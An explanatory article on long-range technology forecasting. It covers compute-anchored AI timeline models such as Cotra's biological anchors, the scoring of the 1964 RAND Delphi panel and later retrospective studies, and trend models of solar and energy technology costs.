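# Anchoring long-range technology forecasts on reference quantities, and how such forecasts have fared

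## What it means to anchor a forecast, and how forecasts are scored

Technology forecasting means estimating when a technical milestone will arrive, such as the year solar power undercuts coal or the year a computer beats the world chess champion. Researchers, companies and governments have made such forecasts since at least the 1960s, often for dates decades away. Some forecasters ask a panel of specialists when they expect the event. Others start with something measurable, such as the falling price of a device or the amount of computation a brain performs, and work out when a trend will reach the level they think the milestone needs. Much of the argument over when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities has been about forecasts of this second kind. Most of the AI milestones still lie in the future, so these forecasts are harder to judge than old ones about solar panels or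 chess.

An anchored forecast has three parts. The anchor is the reference quantity from which the forecaster derives the milestone's date. (In psychology, "anchoring" instead means a bias towards the first number a person hears.) The requirement is the level of that quantity at which the forecaster assumes the milestone will arrive. The growth rate is how fast technology is approaching the requirement. For example, a forecaster who thinks a machine must compute as fast as a human brain takes the brain as the anchor, some number of operations per second as the requirement, and the past growth of computer speed as the rate. The rate does not have to be measured against time. Under Wright's law, often applied to solar panels, cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production.

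### The waiting time

Suppose the quantity now stands at a level P and multiplies by a factor g every year. After t years it has reached P × g^t. Setting this equal to the requirement and taking logarithms gives the wait:

years to wait = log(requirement / present level) / log(yearly growth factor)

The formula works with any base of logarithm, but base ten makes it easy to read. The numerator is then the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) remaining, and the denominator is the number the trend covers in a year, so dividing them gives the wait in years. Tom Davidson used the same calculation in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, on how quickly AI might go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. With a gap of four orders of magnitude and a trend of half an order a year, the simplest version of the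 calculation gives eight years.

An invented case shows how the parts behave. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Say that developers can now afford 10^24 FLOP to build one AI system, that the milestone needs 10^30, and that the affordable amount grows fourfold a year. Six orders of magnitude remain, fourfold growth covers about 0.6 of an order a year, and the wait is about ten years. Other assumptions give other waits, in years:

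| Yearly growth | Requirement 10^29 | Requirement 10^30 | Requirement 10^31 | Requirement 10^36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 12.6 | 15.1 | 17.6 | 30.2 |
| 4x | 8.3 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 19.9 |
| 10x | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 |

If growth is fourfold a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by only 1.7 years, however far off the milestone is. An error in the growth rate moves the date further the more distant the milestone is. Mistaking growth of 2.5x a year for 4x moves the date by five years if the milestone is six orders of magnitude away, and by ten years if it is twelve. To move the date by five years through the requirement alone, a forecaster would have to misjudge it by a factor of more than a thousand.

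Over long gaps, errors in the growth rate can matter more than errors in the anchor, but not always, because plausible anchors can be very far apart. A 2022 explainer by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives central values of about 10^28 and 10^41 FLOP for two anchors within a single model. At fourfold growth a year, getting from the lower value to the higher one would take nearly 22 years.

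### FLOP, algorithmic progress and effective compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second measures how fast a machine runs, and total FLOP measures how much computation a job takes. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^22 FLOP in four months, and a thousand such chips perform 10^25. The total usually matters most for AI forecasts because it measures the size of a training run, in which a model's internal numbers are adjusted using an enormous set of examples. Training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI puts xAI's later Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, and estimates that frontier training runs have grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

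Researchers also find better methods, so the same result takes less computation. This is called algorithmic progress, a slightly misleading name because much of the gain may come from better training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in computation needed for a fixed level of ability from the rise in ability at a fixed amount of computation. For instance, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training computation as the company's GPT-3 of 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From that comparison, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates that efficiency grew by a factor of two to five a year.

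Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth by multiplying physical computation by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. If the methods of 2025 need a tenth of the computation that the methods of 2020 needed, then one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten 2020 FLOP. In the invented case, physical computation grows fourfold a year. If algorithms also improve 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows tenfold a year, and the wait drops from ten years to six. The requirement is still 10^30 FLOP, but it now assumes the methods of the base year.

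Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than hardware growth, and the error ranges on published estimates run from 1.1x to 300x a year. Anson Ho, who reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. If hardware grows fourfold a year, that 80% range puts the wait in the invented case at about 2.6 to 6.6 years.

Hardware growth and algorithmic progress may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern is general, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from running a few old ones on more hardware, and a slowdown in hardware would slow algorithmic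 progress too. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates their results across another five orders of magnitude, so the strength of the effect in today's largest systems is uncertain.

The formula assumes constant growth, but growth rates seldom stay constant. Training runs grew fivefold a year partly because they lasted longer, by about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI expects run length to reach an economic limit of around nine months in about 2027. Without that component, growth would be about 3.6x a year, and the wait for six orders of magnitude of growth would lengthen from 8.6 years to 10.9 unless developers made up the difference with more chips. Growth can also speed up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index of AI capabilities to April 2024. Davidson's report shows how much changes in growth can matter for a fixed gap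 of four orders of magnitude. A fuller treatment of human investment lengthened the wait from eight years to twelve, and adding the help that AI systems would give to AI research cut it to five.

### Where judgement comes in

A forecast built on anchors depends on judgment, as a poll of specialists does, because people choose the numbers that go into it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. She used six anchors, from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up to the computation performed by all animal brains over evolutionary history. No data could settle how much to believe each anchor, so she gave them weights between 5% and 30%, kept 10% for the possibility that all six were too low, and wrote that the question was "dependent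 on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". She thought 25% would also be defensible for that possibility. In her model it means no transformative AI this century, so the probability of transformative AI by 2100 cannot exceed 90% if she uses 10%, or 75% if she uses 25%, whatever trends the model assumes.

Forecasters also use judgement to set growth rates. Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months. She suspected that progress towards a transformative system would be slower, and assumed a halving every two to three years. This reduced the yearly gain from 1.7x to 1.3x or 1.4x. She said she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), it was the most damaging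 error: Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, but later data showed growth of 10.7x. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude would take almost 22 years at the expected rate and under 12 at the later one.

Forecasters can use expert elicitation, a structured way to get numerical estimates from specialists, to ask for a date directly, without a model. Each specialist then weighs hardware, methods, money and everything else at once, and an outsider cannot easily tell which belief produced the answer. With an anchored model, a critic can replace one part and rerun the rest. Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of requirements but allowed for higher spending and for AI's contribution to its own development, among other changes. The median forecast (the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived) moved from 2053 to 2043.

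Direct questioning has one advantage. Specialists can name a later year if they expect a shortage of training data or a long delay between building a system and using it, whereas Davidson's model has no term for either.

### How to check a forecast

The simplest way to score a forecast is to wait until its date and check whether it came true. This works only if the wording makes clear what counts as success. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed past long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2019, cites a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check against the records. He also cites a 1983 forecast that large corporate farms run for absentee owners would not account for "a significant number of farms" by 2000, which is hard to score because it is unclear how many farms would be significant.

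A date alone also doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. An arrival in 2040 does not refute a median forecast of 2050, because the median leaves plenty of room for earlier dates. Given enough forecasts, one can test calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should occur. A single milestone cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Good calibration can also be easy to achieve, for example by giving 50% to coin tosses, so Muehlhauser also wants a comparison with a naive baseline, such as a straight continuation of the past trend.

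He also asks for a proper scoring rule, one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. A common example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%.

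A forecast for ten or thirty years ahead can't be scored until that time has passed, but a hindcast can test the forecasting method sooner. The researcher cuts the data off at some past year, applies the method to what was known then, and compares the result with what followed. Repeating this for many technologies and starting years shows the method's typical error. However, because the researcher knows how things turned out, they may favour technologies that did well or a method that happens to fit them. A hindcast of a trend also tests only the growth rate, not estimates of what an ability requires when no machine has yet reached it.

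One can also check a forecast's inputs early, such as whether computation got cheaper as fast as the forecaster assumed and whether spending rose as much. Such a check can expose a bad growth rate years before the milestone is due, but it is easy to mistake for a check of the outcome. Suppose someone predicts that computers will match the brain's processing speed in 2020 and will then think as well as people do. If the hardware arrives in 2020, the growth rate was right, but we still don't know whether the estimate of the brain's speed was right or whether speed is enough.

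*Forecasting transformative AI*, by Karnofsky, states the assumption that connects the two halves of Cotra's forecast, which is that computing power is the bottleneck and the ability will probably follow once a developer can pay for the training run. But a developer also needs researchers, experiments and a way to give the system an enormous number of tries at the task, and Karnofsky concedes that this might be prohibitively difficult. If a given amount of computing power becomes available and the ability does not follow, that is still evidence that the ability requires more. Cotra reasoned this way about AlphaStar, a game-playing system that took about 10^23 FLOP to train and did not transform the economy. She set the probability of any requirement below that to roughly zero and lowered the probability of requirements up to 10^27 FLOP.

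A correct date does not show that the inputs were right, either. If the forecaster in the invented case assumes a requirement of 10^30 FLOP and fourfold growth, but the true values are 10^34 FLOP and tenfold growth, the forecast of ten years is still correct even though both inputs are wrong.

Agreement with current opinion is weaker evidence than any of these checks. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model in 2025 and got a date of 2030 for AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work, which matched prevailing opinion in early 2026. But many people who held that opinion had been watching the same growth figures, so their agreement adds little independent support. The forecast can't be scored until the milestone arrives or 2030 passes without it.

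## The 1964 RAND expert panel and the scoring of old forecasts

The target dates of most technology forecasts from the 1960s have passed, so researchers can compare the forecasts with what happened. One of the best documented sets comes from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked specialists what science and technology would bring over the next fifty years, without anchoring the forecasts on a reference quantity. They argued that governments were already planning decades ahead based on somebody's intuition, so it made sense to collect experts' intuitions systematically.

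### How the panel worked

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography, and the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The respondents formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart.

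The panel used the Delphi method, which Helmer and colleagues had developed at RAND. The experts answer separately and never meet. The organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers, and each expert can then revise their own. The method is meant to reduce the influence that persuasive or eminent speakers can have in a meeting, and people's reluctance to abandon an opinion they have voiced in public.

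The science panel first listed breakthroughs that its members thought were urgently needed and achievable within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the answers into 49 items. In the second round, each expert assigned probabilities to a series of time periods for every item, and the organisers used these to calculate the year by which that expert gave the item a 50% chance. They reported the median of those years and the quartiles, which bound the middle half of the answers. In the third and fourth rounds, they told the panel where opinion stood, asked dissenters for their reasons and shared some of those reasons with the panel.

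The median forecast for drugs that change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 within a few months. But Gordon and Helmer had also changed the question. They first asked about "popular use of personality control drugs" and later about widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, other than alcohol, to produce specific changes in personality. The panels' membership had changed too, and in five of the six panels, more than 40% of participants filled in only one questionnaire. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they could not tell how much of the movement came from the feedback.

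When the experts answered a question again, the gap between the quartiles of their answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. This greater agreement does not mean that their predicted dates became more accurate.

### What the panel expected and what happened

| Forecast | Median (quartiles) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 (1967–1970) | Intelsat reached worldwide coverage in 1969 |
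| Ability to correct some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | French doctors reported success against an inherited immune deficiency in 2000 |
| Controlled thermonuclear (fusion) power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No fusion power station by 2000 or in the 25 years after |
| Substantial control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 (1987–2000) | Not achieved |
| Commercial travel around the world by ballistic rocket | 2000 (1985–never) | Not achieved |
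| Machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 (1984–2000) | No such machine by 2000 |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | Too vague to judge |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 (1983–2000) | Too vague to judge |
| Widespread, accepted use of personality-changing drugs | 1983 (1980–2000) | Too vague to judge |

The gene forecast is more impressive than the satellite forecast, which looked only a few years ahead at a programme already under way. A minority of the panel had expected the genetic advance to take longer or never happen, because they thought doctors would have to intervene in the embryo. The French team avoided that difficulty by altering blood-forming cells taken from infants.

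The space forecasts did worst. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world in 1984 includes a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, and the panel expected people to land on Mars by 2000. None of this has happened. In 1964 American space spending was rising steeply, and the experts had a firm timetable to work from. Spending then fell, and several forecasts failed together.

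The population panel's forecast was less accurate than a simple trend would have been. The panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, up from about 3.1 billion in 1963, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Growth of 2% a year, close to the rate of the early 1960s, would have given about 6.4 billion. The panel deliberately went below the trend because it expected birth control to spread. This is only one case, and population is an unusually steady quantity.

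The item on IQ tests is the closest the study came to a forecast of human-level AI. It was originally about when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, which the automation panel found hard to date. Gordon and Helmer replaced this with a test score and later added that "comprehends" in the new wording meant only the ability to answer printed questions. Between the last two rounds, the median moved from 1995 to 1990 and the upper quartile from 2025 to 2000. Clarifying the question brought the experts' estimates closer together, but the median was still much too early.

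Other items were vague. Forecasters in 1975 could predict tomorrow's weather fairly well but not next month's, and the panel never said which it meant by "reliable". Tranquillisers were widely used by the 1970s, but they may not be what the panel meant by drugs that change personality. Gordon and Helmer conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous.

They also did not claim that the forecasts were reliable, and described the exercise as mapping possible futures. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, argues that an uncertain forecast can still be useful if it helps planners tell genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind. By that standard, "1985 to never" for rocket travel was a more useful answer than "1980 to 2000" for fusion.

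### Scoring 435 forecasts by one rule

Picking out hits and misses like this can support almost any view of long-range forecasting, so Open Philanthropy paid for a systematic count. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, started with 17 documents dated between 1964 and 2000 that contained forecasts for at least ten years ahead, then dropped one that only repeated other people's forecasts. The remaining 16 contained 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, and Mullins's team established the outcomes of 435. Only 128 of those were about technology. The others covered population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment.

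Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast span on either side of the forecast date. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 had a ten-year span, so the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If the document gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside that range. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

| Method | Successes | Success rate | Documents |
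|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert sourcing | 10 of 61 | 16% | 1 |

The remaining 15 forecasts used other methods or a mixture, too few of each to support a conclusion.

The 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. Mullins found about the same success rate at every distance (34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20, and 36% beyond 20), but because the longer forecasts were allowed larger errors, these rates do not show that distant events are as easy to date as near ones.

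The rule also allows larger errors for fast-growing quantities than for slow-growing ones. Suppose a forecaster in 1980 predicts how fast computers will be in 2000, and computer speed doubles every two years. The rule allows six years of error, or three doublings, so the forecast speed can be wrong by a factor of eight and still count as a success. If the quantity is a population growing by 1.5% a year, six years of growth is only about 9%, and any larger error counts as a failure.

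The gap between 48% for quantitative trends and 16% for experts is weaker evidence for trend extrapolation than it looks, because almost all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study. Mullins's table lists that study as the only document with expert sourcing, though the breakdown by document attributes one of the 61 expert forecasts to a US intelligence report published in 2000 and the rest to RAND. Any weakness of expert judgement therefore can't be separated from the study's other features, including its choice of topics, its loose wording and its date at the height of the space race.

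Success rates also varied widely among the quantitative documents. A NASA study succeeded in 68% of cases, a United Nations study of urban and rural population in 43%, and a UN study of agriculture in 20%. If Mullins had included only the agricultural study, trend analysis would have scored about the same as the RAND panel.

### Other scorings, with other yardsticks

An earlier study from the same firm, published by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues in 2013, also included shorter-range technology forecasts. It found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were better at predicting when. The first part of that finding does not hold in Mullins's long-range data. After Mullins removed extreme cases, 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true, whether or not on the predicted date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts from quantitative trends. But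 nearly all the expert forecasts were RAND's, so the difference may only mean that the RAND panel considered bolder ideas, such as lunar bases and weather control.

Another much-studied set of forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. It lists a hundred technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight technical experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?". He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction" that had come true.

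About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Muehlhauser (2017) notes that Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also listed less likely innovations separately, and said they would accept roughly even odds on these, "give or take a factor of five". That allows probabilities of up to 83% for the second list, so they presumably put the first hundred higher still, which would mean they were badly overconfident.

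About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, against less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to steady improvements in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. This comparison between fields is cleaner than Mullins's comparison of methods, because the same people made all the forecasts at the same time and the same judges scored them. It still doesn't show that a visible trend was enough to make a forecast accurate. The economist Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, observes that anyone in 1966 who had extended past progress would have expected far too much in materials, transport and pharmacology, and too little only in electronics. Those other fields had trends too, and it is much easier now than it was in 1967 to see which trends would last.

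In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 and found an average accuracy of 0.76. They published two years before the target date, so they were partly judging where the technology was heading.

The success rates of 76% for military forecasts, 45% for Kahn and Wiener and 16% for the RAND panel should not be ranked against each other, because the scoring rules differed. Albright's judges asked whether an innovation had arrived by 2000, so one that appeared in 1980 could count as a success. Under the 30% rule, a 1967 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeds only if the event falls between about 1990 and 2010. Mullins also scored *The Year 2000*, using a different selection of its forecasts, and got 12 successes out of 32, or 38%. The book's success rate can be 38%, 45% or 80%, depending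 on the scoring rule and which forecasts are counted.

### Does the gap between trends and experts survive?

Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed studies of this kind in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. He objected to vague wording, the lack of a baseline, and how seldom old forecasts come with a stated level of confidence. All three problems matter for the gap between 48% and 16%.

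Vague wording hurt the RAND panel more than the trend forecasters, whose forecasts, such as a city's population, gave numbers that a researcher can check. The panel forecast a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, although soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942. Mullins found several such cases, where the event seemed to have happened before the forecast. These cases help explain why the events that did happen came on average six years earlier than the panel forecast, even though most of its famous failures were too optimistic. The average also leaves out events that never happened, since they have no date to compare.

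In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser adds that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. This approach suits a forecast of a Moon landing better than a forecast of a population's size in a given year. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, although Open Philanthropy had commissioned it.

The RAND panel stated its confidence more clearly than most forecasters. Its dates were 50% dates, and Gordon and Helmer also asked several panels for the year by which the event was 90% likely. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. These two figures allow a rough check of calibration. If the probabilities follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve when time is on a logarithmic scale), about half of the probability falls inside the 30% window, so roughly half of the forecasts of a well-calibrated panel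 should have succeeded. Only 16% did, which suggests that the panel performed badly by its own standard as well as by comparison with trends.

However, part of the shortfall may come from the scoring. Mullins's data give the forecast of reliable weather prediction as "between 1972 and 1988", which are the panel's quartiles. These show how much the experts disagreed about the 50% date, not a range in which the panel was confident the event would happen, since half of the experts had put their 50% dates outside it.

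The lack of a baseline is the most serious problem. Mullins calculated that random guessing would succeed 21% of the time, slightly more often than the expert forecasts, which succeeded 17% of the time once extreme cases were removed. The study nevertheless reports that every method beat guessing. Its test showed only that no method was significantly worse than guessing, which is a much weaker result. A single guessing rate also doesn't adjust for the difficulty of each question. Urban populations are measured regularly and change slowly, whereas nobody had ever built a fusion power station or a lunar base. Continuing the past trend would make a better baseline, but most of the RAND questions had no series of past data.

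Muehlhauser also complains that such studies can seldom identify what caused a difference in accuracy. Mullins reports a probability of 0.0001 that a gap as large as the one between experts and quantitative trends would arise by chance. That probability was calculated as if the forecasts were independent, but the same experts made most of the RAND forecasts under the same assumptions, and a single change in American space policy could make several of them wrong. Sixty forecasts from one study are therefore much weaker evidence about experts in general than sixty forecasts from separate studies would be.

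Later research has avoided some of these faults. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored probabilities that people gave in 1988 and 1997 for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists and generalists answered the same questions, so question difficulty could not explain a difference in their scores. Specialists did better on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Comparing experts with trends in the same way requires forecasts of the same quantity from both, which researchers have since obtained for the cost of energy technologies.

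## The cost of solar panels and other energy technologies: experts against trend models

Energy technologies allow a fairer comparison of experts and trends than the RAND panel did. Specialists and formulas can forecast the same number, such as the price of a solar panel per watt, and their forecasts can later be checked against sales data. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) shows that the costs of these technologies have also moved very differently. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 money) and $0.82 in 2013. Coal cost about the same, after inflation, as it had in 1890. Electricity from new American nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive.

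### Two laws of falling cost

Moore's law originally described computer chips: Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised version applies the same constant percentage change to the cost of any technology:

cost after t years = cost now × e^(−at)

Here a is the amount by which the natural logarithm of the cost falls each year. For solar modules a was about 0.10 from 1980 to 2013, a price fall of 9.5% a year. Starting from $0.82 in 2013, the formula gives 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15, in 2030. It can also estimate when solar will become as cheap as a rival technology. If the rival cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and its cost stayed constant, solar would match that cost after ln(3) / 0.10 years, or about 11 years, in 2024.

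Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It replaces time with cumulative production, the total amount ever made:

cost later = cost now × (cumulative production later / cumulative production now)^(−b)

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate the experience exponent b for solar modules at 0.38. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore cuts the cost by 23%, since 2^(−0.38) is about 0.77. For the cost to fall to a third of its starting level, cumulative production must grow 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That would take about nine years if cumulative production kept growing at its earlier rate of about 37% a year, and nearly 21 years if growth slowed to 15%. Moore's law would give the same date in both cases, because it makes cost depend on time and not on production.

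Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. In their hindcasts, Wright's law did best and Moore's law came close behind. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

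### How wide the range should be

A forecast price is of little use without some idea of how wrong it could be, which depends on what happens to costs after an unusual year. Nagy and colleagues assumed that costs return to a fixed trend line. Their solar data ended in 2009, after costly materials had pushed prices up for several years, so their forecast for 2010 dropped sharply, back to that line. Farmer and Lafond instead treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes from its previous level by the long-run trend (the drift) plus a random shock, so a shock that raises the cost by 10% also raises every later forecast by 10%.

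This model makes it possible to calculate how forecast errors grow. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, and suppose that a forecaster looks t years ahead after measuring the trend over m yearly changes. The error comes from two sources:

- **Future shocks.** Each has variance K². If they are independent, t of them have a total variance of K² × t.
- **The estimated trend.** The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m past changes, so the estimate has variance K²/m. The forecast repeats the same mistake every year, which makes the error t times as large after t years and its variance t² times as large. This gives K² × t²/m.

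Past and future shocks are independent of each other in the model, so the variances add up:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (t + t²/m)

A further correction accounts for K being an estimate. It doubles the expected squared error, relative to the estimated K, when m is 5, but adds only about 7% when m is 33.

The two sources of uncertainty contribute equally when t equals m. When t is larger, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the trend. The table uses solar's K of 0.15 and leaves out the correction for estimating K. The typical error is one standard deviation, written as a factor by which the forecast cost may be too high or too low.

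| Years ahead | t + t²/m with 5 yearly changes | Typical error | t + t²/m with 33 yearly changes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1.6x | 5.8 | 1.4x |
| 10 | 30 | 2.3x | 13.0 | 1.7x |
| 20 | 100 | 4.5x | 32.1 | 2.3x |

Farmer and Lafond then ran a hindcast on 53 technologies. They used six years of data, which give five yearly changes, to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the starting point forward a year and repeated the process, making 6,391 forecasts in all. Costs are much more erratic for some technologies than for others, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated K for that technology. This let them pool the errors and test whether the formula predicted their size.

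Errors grew with forecasting distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The yearly shocks were not independent, because one year of unusually fast progress tended to follow another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched both the growth of the errors and their overall distribution. However, they chose the strength of the correlation (0.63 in their model) to fit the forecast errors. Averaging the values estimated from each technology's own history gave only 0.25, which their tests rejected. The hindcast is therefore not a fully independent test of the ranges, although a single value had to fit all 20 forecasting distances.

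The correlation greatly widens the range of the solar forecast. With independent shocks, the 95% range for the price in 2030 is about $0.03 to $0.67 per watt, with about a 1% chance that solar modules will cost more than in 2013. With correlated shocks, the range is $0.02 to $1.13 and the chance is 5%. The central forecast is $0.15 in both cases. The forecast of when solar will catch up with the cheaper rival is just as uncertain. The model gives a 50% chance that solar will be cheaper in 2024, but only about a 72% chance that it will be cheaper in 2030, even if the rival's price stays constant.

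These ranges may still be too narrow for a technology that might not keep improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount over their full records, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster partway through those records could not have known which technologies to leave out. The hindcast therefore shows how accurate forecasts are for technologies that keep improving. It also relies heavily on industrial chemicals, many of them from a single book published in 1972. Even in this favourable sample, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

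### Why Wright's law gains so little

Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast only slightly better, even though it uses more information. When one law gave a large error, the other usually gave a similar error in the same direction. The test also favored Wright's law, because the researchers gave it the actual future production figures. A forecaster using Wright's law in 2013 to predict the cost of solar panels in 2030 would first have had to predict how many panels factories would make by then.

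The economist Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why a formula based on cumulative production can give the same answer as one based on time. If cumulative production grows by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount each year. In the solar data of Lafond and colleagues, that amount was 0.318. Multiplying it by Wright's exponent of 0.38 gives a yearly fall in log cost of 0.121, which matches the fall they measured directly.

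Cumulative production grows more steadily than annual production because a running total smooths out booms and slumps. For the industrial chemical ethanolamine, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.076 for production and 0.005 for cumulative production. To separate the effect of production from that of time, researchers need technologies whose cumulative production has grown unevenly, and these are uncommon in the data.

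The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. If production drives costs down, subsidies make later panels cheaper. If costs fall with time regardless of production, the government could save money by waiting. Causation may also run the other way, since cheaper panels attract more buyers, which raises production. Lafond and colleagues consider the correlation between production and cost well established, but not the causal link. For a forecast that assumes business as usual, they recommend Moore's law because it is simpler and almost as accurate.

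### Experts and models forecast the same costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert and trend forecasts of the same costs, which Mullins did not do. They compared what expert elicitations and four models would have predicted for 2019 from various earlier years. The models based their forecasts on either time, as in Moore's law, or deployment, as in Wright's law. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, lists the six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen.

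Each method gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost 90% of the time if the method is well calibrated. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. A wider range is more likely to contain the true cost even when its central forecast is poor, and the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models' in the forecasts Meng and colleagues produced for 2030. But the models' medians were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies, so their advantage did not come only from wider ranges.

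Both the experts and the models were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market changes accelerated progress across the energy sector. If so, the five misses may share a single cause, like the RAND panel's failed space forecasts. The forecasts also covered ten years at most. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part in the study, reports that the researchers did not think their result showed that models are better in most cases.

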